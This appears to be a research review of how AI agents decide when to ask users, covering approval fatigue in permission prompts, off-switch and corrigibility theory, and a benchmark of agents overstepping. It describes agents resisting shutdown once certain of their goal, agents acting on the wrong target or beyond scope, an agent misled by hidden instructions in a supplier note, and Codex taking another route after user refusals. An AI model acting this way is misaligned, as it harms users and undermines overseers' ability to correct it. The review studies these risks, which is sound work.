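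The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). Its example was an agent that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) put more weight on agents continuing the task, filling in details themselves while controlling the side effects of their actions.

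OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and use good judgement in situations those instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. An agent that remembers that a user always works in fiscal quarters doesn't need to ask which kind of quarter the user means, unless the memory is out of date.

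Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, and against the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces the user's judgement with the model's. By Mowshowitz's account, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the different readings if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. Covering the different readings of the sales report request might mean including both calendar and fiscal quarters. This wouldn't work for the shirts, because returning both would be wrong.

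Anthropic says its training favours pausing but warns against doing it too often, while OpenAI's March post favours continuing but limits side effects. The two approaches are compatible in principle, since under both an agent would choose a sensible chart colour without asking and would ask before deleting files it isn't sure about. They differ more in cases between these two, such as the choice of quarters in the sales report. A general statement can't settle those cases, and Mowshowitz criticises many of the new Spec's examples for having answers too obvious to show a model what to do in hard cases.

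Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new Model Spec lets users explicitly override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override before. Agents may also not fully follow the Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

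## What do people do when agents ask them?

Users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of its permission prompts, and many developers say they often approve some kinds of action without looking closely. Researchers know much less about how people answer clarification questions. Both kinds of request need attention from someone who is usually busy with other work.

### How often Claude asks and how often people interrupt

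Anthropic's February 2026 study compared Claude's questions with people's interruptions in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, using Claude's own ratings of task complexity. As mentioned earlier, Claude's questions increased more with complexity than people's interruptions did.

The body of the study reports that Claude asks questions more often than people interrupt it, but gives no ratio. It uses "more than twice" only to compare Claude's questions on the hardest tasks with its questions on the easiest. Summaries of the study sometimes say instead that Claude asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

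These were the most common reasons for stopping and interrupting. The reasons for stopping come from a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
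| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Only the 13% clearly consists of questions to clarify an underspecified request. A choice between approaches may depend on a preference only the user knows, or it may be a technical decision Claude could have made itself. Credentials usually have to come from a person, however good the agent's judgement is.

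The study covers one company's models, and privacy rules limited how far Anthropic could check Claude's labels against the conversations. It also didn't test whether the questions came at the right moment.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work with coding agents logged publicly. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

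The two studies are compatible, because Claude can ask questions more often than people interrupt it even if both are rare. But the second study suggests that developers mostly redirect an agent after it has finished a turn, rather than stopping it or answering its questions. Some of this pushback is a normal part of working together, and the data can't show how much of it a well-timed question would have prevented.

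### What changes with experience

Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

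According to Anthropic, experienced users interrupt more because they change how they supervise. Someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing, and seldom needs to interrupt. Once actions run without approval, interrupting becomes the main way to stop a mistake. This explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The product's default settings also required approval for each action, so new users started out supervising that way whether or not they preferred it.

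The rise in auto-approval may also come partly from differences between people. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing from the start to let it run.

A higher rate of interruption also doesn't show that people are watching the rest of the time. In a separate sample from Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

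### What a high approval rate means

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer more requests. The usual evidence for it is from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Neither post describes its sample, so the difference may not be a trend.

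A high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may be safe to approve. Suppose a user should refuse 30 out of 1,000 requests. A careful user who refuses only those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who refuses 30 requests at random has the same rate, but will catch only about one of the bad ones. To tell these users apart, a researcher has to know which requests were bad.

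Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users click without reading. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users therefore don't agree to everything, but a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command, so the comparison can't show how carefully they read the commands.

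Many users avoid some or all of the permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Approval rates don't count actions that ran without a prompt.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have run in auto mode by default, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The 93% and 97% figures therefore describe a way of supervising agents that Anthropic has begun to replace.

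### Requests that people should have refused

Before changing the default, Anthropic had a research vendor test how well people catch dangerous commands. The vendor paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

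Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They had little to lose by approving it, since the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and it doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest.

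In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background did better. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

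Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. They answered an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 in the other group.

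If the number of prompts were the main cause of careless approvals, the group with fewer prompts should have done better. But the groups' approvals are not fully comparable. People who chose "never" for private data didn't see those requests, which left the more permissive participants to answer them. Yan also assigned some later participants to the rule-setting group instead of randomizing them. The study took people about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after hundreds of prompts.

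Some of the overreach was also welcome. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. The group refused about two thirds of the other overreach.

### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about permission requests. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

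Survey respondents may also overstate how careful they are. On another question, 70.1% of the respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, recruiting them through the research platform Prolific, social media and referrals. They asked how often the developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. For at least one kind, 64% answered "often" or "very often". The share was lower for each individual kind, ranging from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

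Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This was more common among developers who knew of at least one past security or privacy problem (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

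Both surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to report, and neither drew a representative sample. Approving without close review can also be reasonable because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the action may be familiar or low-risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Saving attention for those requests is sensible if the agent's routine actions are safe.

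Salerno and colleagues warn developers of permission systems against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. Several interviewees said they clicked through requests because there were too many to read or they had a deadline. A system that learned from those approvals would no longer ask about actions its user had stopped checking.

### Approval in reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports covered 13 harnesses and dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. In 158 of the reports, an agent did confirmed harm, such as erasing a drive. The researchers developed their categories by labelling 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label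 the full set and checked its work.

The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, which the user can't check without opening the script.

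Zhong and colleagues attribute users' choice to let agents run without asking to fatigue, since agents that ask can send hundreds of prompts in a session. Fatigue probably does explain the choice for many users, but the same category would include someone who turned off the prompts on the first day to save time. The reports also can't show how often approval leads to damage, because people rarely publish accounts of commands that worked.

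### Do clarification questions cause the same fatigue?

Most of the evidence above concerns permission prompts. These come often, look alike and should usually be approved, so approving them easily becomes a habit. A clarification question is usually different each time, and the user has to choose or write an answer. That should make it harder to answer without thinking, although users might also get into the habit of picking the first option in a list when it looks plausible.

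In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions are ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to check before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers who found it more demanding to handle "approval requests and other interruptions" were slightly more likely to say they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand. But the survey item on interruptions combines permission prompts with questions, so it can't show whether questions alone have that effect.

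*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that answering questions can make people less careful, even when the questions are too few to tire anyone. Its 180 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half received a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement.

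| Measure | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations in which the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The difference in naming faults could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Participants who answered questions were also more satisfied and felt better understood, though they didn't report more trust in the assistant. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange itself reassures people, because in ordinary conversation people establish that they have understood each other by asking and answering questions.

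People were most likely to miss faults close to what the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether they want to install it themselves, then recommends one they can install but that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of fault, compared with 43% when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant hadn't asked about.

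Participants may have accepted recommendations more often partly because their answers made the recommendations fit their preferences better. A better fit does not explain as well why they named only 23% of the faults close to a question, compared with 37% of the others. The experiment used prepared recommendations for imaginary decisions, so the effect may be smaller when people check an agent's work on something they own.

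### What makes a question easier to answer well

A request is easier to judge if it describes the consequences of the agent's next action as well as the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

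The researchers had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
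| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version of the screen quoted the user's rule, stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked to the evidence for that. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because after adjustment the difference from the full log ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right.

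People take longer to answer better requests. At the median times in the table, answering 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence stated. In the earlier model of when to ask, the extra time makes each question a greater burden, so it makes sense to reserve the fuller screen for actions that could do serious harm.

A preview of the changes may also help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show the changed lines in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. They suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely. They recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, and show which files an action will touch. Salerno and colleagues would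 have agents also show whether the action can be undone, because practitioners already consider this.

The choice of answers a tool offers also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let the user edit an action as well as approve or reject it. If an agent proposes to return the right shirt for store credit, a user who wants the money back can change just the form of refund. Simply rejecting the action wouldn't tell the agent what was wrong.

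Refusals can also be ambiguous in scope. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. The researchers recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action, such as reading a password file, or any approach that needs the password.

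There is less evidence about how to word clarification questions. Zheng and colleagues gave each question two options, with a benefit and a drawback for each, and chose questions whose answers could affect the recommendation. They didn't compare this format with others, so the experiment can't show that it helped. Annotators in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found needless questions more tiring than useful ones, which is a reason to leave out any question whose answer would change nothing. Because answering questions may also make people check the agent's work less, an agent could list the user's fixed requirements beside its finished work and show whether it met each one. In the smart lock example, the two-week delivery would appear next to the one-week deadline.

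## Why might an agent that is unsure of its goal defer to a person?

An agent that tries to do what a person wants, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to let the person decide. In the earlier rule for when to ask, questions are mainly a way to save time. Similar reasoning applies to safety, because it suggests how an agent could come to accept correction without being forced to by a rule. The argument depends on several conditions, and researchers have found ways that most of them can fail.

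### The off-switch game

An agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent that is unsure of its goal would behave differently.

In their game, the agent is considering one action and has three choices. It can act without consulting anyone, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The agent wants whatever is best for the person, but doesn't know how much the action is worth to them. Call that worth U, and count switching off as 0. If the person always knows and chooses what is best for them, the three choices are worth:

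acting = average of U

switching off = 0

deferring = average of (U or 0, whichever is larger)

The larger of U and 0 is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least as high as both the value of acting and the value of switching off. If the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

Suppose an agent is considering deleting a folder of old drafts. It estimates a 70% chance that the user wants them gone, in which case deleting them is worth +10, and a 30% chance that the user wants to keep them, in which case deleting them is worth −20.

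| Choice | User wants them gone (70%) | User wants to keep them (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the user decide | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Deferring is worth 6 more than deleting, because the user blocks the deletion exactly when it would do harm. This gain is again the value of information, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, because the agent learns from the user's decision whether the action is good.

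The agent must therefore treat the user's decision as evidence. If it treated the off switch as a random event, deferring would only make the action less likely to happen. With a 50% chance of being switched off, waiting would be worth 0.5, and the agent would do better to delete the drafts at once.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real users sometimes block good actions and approve bad ones. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e. This is more than 1, the value of acting without asking, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. If the user approves everything, deferring is also worth 1.

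Refusing good actions and approving bad ones affect the value of deferring separately, so it can be written as 7 × (share of good actions approved) − 6 × (share of bad actions approved). With the approval rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, the value is 3.1 for the screen with a short description and 4.6 for the one that stated the consequence. In the test Anthropic commissioned, people approved about 86% of dangerous commands. At that rate, deferring is worth at most 1.8, and if the same people refused more than 12% of good actions, the agent would do better by acting alone. Those studies used other tasks, but the figures show how much the case for deferring depends on the person.

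Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a user who errs less often as the stakes rise. This assumption favours deferring more than a fixed error rate would. The dangerous-command test gives some reason to doubt it, although those testers had little at stake. They also accept that some people should not have the switch at all. For example, a toddler should not be able to switch off the driverless car taking them to preschool, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

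The game also leaves out the time the user spends answering. If that time is worth more than 6 points, the agent in the example should delete the drafts without asking.

### When the agent is sure of itself

As the agent becomes more confident, it gains less by deferring, and the user must make fewer mistakes for deferring to remain worthwhile. The table uses the same payoffs.

| Agent's confidence that the drafts are unwanted | Value of deleting | Value of deferring to a perfect user | User error rate above which the agent acts alone |
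|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The calculation uses the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. An agent that is 99% sure will bypass a user who errs 5% of the time, even if the user badly wants to keep the drafts. Such confident errors were common in the tests described earlier.

A designer might respond by making the agent less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the incentive to defer, but past a certain point it made the agent less useful, because the agent ignored what it had learned about the user. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from, and an agent in a real office has a great many.

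### When the agent has the wrong model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens if programmers make a mistake in the agent's goal. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the programmers have written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the agent calculates the bad outcome as +54.

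The faulty agent is still unsure what the person wants, but its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to listen. It thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1, so nothing the person says would change its choice. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders they give.

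Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. If the agent always obeys, the person can average 0.9 by ordering the safe action and switching off any agent that does something else. But Carey describes another version in which the faulty agent avoids reaching the point where the switch works. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and that the agent has no incentive to remove. Permission prompts, which the harness enforces, partly follow this recommendation.

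An agent can also have the wrong model of the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that can refuse orders. If the person sometimes gives a poor order, a robot that works out their preferences from past orders does better than one that always obeys, provided its model of the person is accurate. It can only do better by disobeying, because a robot that follows every order can do no better than the person giving them.

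A robot may wrongly disobey when its model omits something the person cares about. Suppose a user who wants to cut emissions tells a travel agent program to book a train that is slower and more expensive than the flight. If the program's model includes only price and journey time, the order can only look like a mistake. In simulations, robots whose models left out relevant considerations disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that tracked irrelevant considerations as well as the relevant ones obeyed more than they needed to, but still learned to perform as well as possible.

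Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing considerations. The robot obeys its first few orders regardless (ten in their simulations). For each one, it records whether its model would have led it to obey if that were the only order it had seen. Unless the answer is nearly always yes, it keeps obeying. This helped in the simulations, but Carey describes a case where the check fails. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one that looks similar may predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial and then carry out the bad action every time. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

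### When the agent has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. If the agent could find out from the user's email whether they still want the drafts, it could get the full 7 points by itself. Deferring to a user who errs 10% of the time would give it only 5.7.

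This is good for the user if the agent interprets the email correctly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, worries about the case where it doesn't, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. As long as the AI is unsure of the colour, it has some reason to let people switch it off, since whatever they make next will probably be the right colour. But it would do better to ask people what colour they like and then resist being switched off. The AI's clarification question is sensible, but the answer removes its only reason to defer.

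Russell replied that this AI is certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out every other goal from the start. An agent that starts with a broad range of possible goals would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Russell added that if the agent ended up with a goal only 0.1% off, people would probably still be far better off than without it.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it expects to find no more evidence worth having, even if it is still uncertain. An agent that can predict that it will reach this point already has a reason to protect itself from being switched off. Yudkowsky also expects any learning rule people now know how to write down to converge on values far from human ones.

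According to the post, the main question is whether an agent could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Work by Carey and by Milli and colleagues suggests that it could, since a sign error or a missing consideration is enough. Neither that work nor the exchange establishes Yudkowsky's stronger claim that the result would be disastrous for every known rule. But Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty makes an agent defer only while it expects to learn something from the person, and that people may want to stop it after that.

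One alternative is to make deference part of the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate values, including deference, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth. Success at the task has the lowest priority, so no amount of it can outweigh the others. The paper proves a limit on how often such an agent would violate its safety values, even if it had learned each one slightly wrong.

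### When the agent knows something the person does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a user wants to delete some files, and the agent has code that might do it. The user knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and the agent knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

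| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks whether to run the code, but can't say whether the code is old or new. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The agent skips the question for the user's benefit, but even a perfectly rational user then loses the chance to stop it from running old code.

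If the agent could say which type of code it had, the user could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. This agrees with a general result in the paper that an agent can leave every decision to the person if it can pass on everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information, giving the agent less, or allowing limited communication made the best agent defer less often.

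Other agents can also weaken the incentive to defer. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each accept human intervention when alone will still accept it in a group. If two rival agents each expect the other to act without asking, both may do so, because waiting for approval could put their own users at a disadvantage.

### Can an agent avoid catastrophe by asking for help?

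These games concern a single decision, but small risks add up over many decisions. A 0.1% chance of disaster at each of 1,000 steps makes a disaster 63% likely overall. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how often an agent must ask to keep the total risk low. They define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair, including a serious medical error.

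At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never finds out how risky its actions were. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the agent's. Ideally, as the period gets longer, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks would shrink towards zero.

Their first result is that no agent can achieve this in general. For any agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero, there are settings in which the mentor would never cause a catastrophe but the agent is nearly certain to. To avoid this, an agent has to keep asking on a steady share of steps, however long it has run. The result describes the worst case, so an agent that seldom asks may do well in an easier setting.

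The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent choose in the others. Suppose there are 25,000 groups and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It never asks about at least 96% of the groups, so it has to guess in those and gets about 480,000 steps wrong. If each wrong guess has an average one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has less than a 1% chance of avoiding one.

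The second, more encouraging result is that if an agent could learn the mentor's way of deciding in an ordinary setting, where it can recover from mistakes, it can also learn it where mistakes are catastrophic, as long as it can ask for help. Both the regret and the rate of asking then approach zero. A mentor who approves every payment below a fixed limit is learnable in this sense because each answer narrows down where the limit is. Formally, the set of policies the mentor might follow must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated on a few cases. Both dimensions measure how complicated the set's patterns of decisions can be.

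The agent in the proof keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and lowers that weight when the policy disagrees with one of the mentor's answers. The agent asks at random on some steps, and also whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation. The random questions keep wrong actions rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep the risk of each one small.

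The guarantee depends on three further assumptions:

- The mentor is safe. The agent becomes nearly as safe as the mentor, so a mentor who approves dangerous commands passes that risk on.
- An action that the mentor considers right in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.
- The agent can measure how similar two situations are.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work, where one wrong move can spoil everything that follows. Over time, such an agent earns almost as much per step as its mentor while asking less often. But the decline in questions can be extremely slow. If describing a situation takes 10 numbers, the limit on questions grows with the number of steps to the power 21/22. Ignoring constant factors, that allows about 534,000 questions in the first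 million steps and 390 million in the first billion, so the share of steps on which the agent may ask falls only from 53% to 39%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting from existing data could reduce the number of questions.

They also point out that measuring similarity perfectly would mean recognising every unfamiliar situation, which nobody knows how to do. The request to return a shirt, for example, would look familiar until the agent opened the order history.

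## Do agents ask where mistakes would do the most harm?

The earlier rule for when to ask implies that an unsure agent should ask more readily as the harm from a mistake grows. In tests, agents mostly don't do this. They ask more when they can't tell which file or server the user means, but hardly more when a mistake would do wide damage.

### Unclear targets and wide damage

Ji and colleagues varied these two things separately. Their 69 kinds of task involve running software systems, such as deleting old branches of a code project, restarting a service or silencing an alert. They based each one on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For each kind of task they wrote one complete instruction, then produced 31 others by changing three things, for 2,208 instructions in all:

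- **Intent:** how clearly the user states the action, at four levels.
- **Target:** how precisely the instruction identifies what to act on, at four levels. The clearest gives a unique name, and the least clear uses a phrase like "the old one" that fits several things.
- **Blast radius:** how far the effects of a mistaken action would spread and how hard they would be to undo, at two levels. The action affects either a contained system or a shared or production system, which other people depend on.

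The environment and the correct action stayed the same in all 32 versions, and the agents could act without anyone's confirmation. After each run, a program checked what had changed in the system. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else. It had a wrong target if the agent acted on something else, such as deleting a colleague's branch instead of the old one. It was overscope if the agent did more than the task required, such as deleting the old branch with a command that also removed others. Either mistake counted as overstepping, and many runs contained both.

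Agents asked more often each time the target became less clear. Blast radius made little difference to whether they asked or acted. The table shows the change from the clearest instruction to the least clear, or from contained damage to wide damage. The last two columns count only runs in which the agent acted.

| What changed | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe success, if it acted | Wrong target, if it acted |
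|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

Even with the least clear targets, agents acted in most runs, and three quarters of those runs affected the wrong thing.

According to the paper's abstract, agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those percentages are also based only on runs in which the agent acted. Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

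| Agent | Acted | Overstepped, of all runs | Overstepped, of runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

The two measures rank the agents differently. DeepSeek-v4 was no more likely than the others to overstep when it acted, but it acted so often that it overstepped in more runs than any other agent. It also succeeded safely in the largest share of runs, 36.8%, so it would rank first on a test that counted only successes.

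There are several reasons to interpret the small effect of blast radius cautiously. A quarter of the instructions gave the target a unique name, which left less to ask about, however wide the damage might be. Only the wording of the instruction changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same thing in both versions. The vaguer statements of intent also contained hints of a production system, so some of the 14-point fall in action in that row may be a response to danger.

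The pooled figures also give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, which acted in 83% of runs at either level. If all five agents count equally, the share of runs with an action falls from 58.0% when the system is contained to 55.9% when other people rely on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the ask rate rose from 42.0% to 47.1%. These changes are small given how much the two situations differ.

Two of the three models are small, and larger ones might be more careful. If confirmation had been switched on, a person could have stopped some of the mistakes. Ji and colleagues describe their test as a stress test of agents working alone, not a prediction of how often accidents happen in practice.

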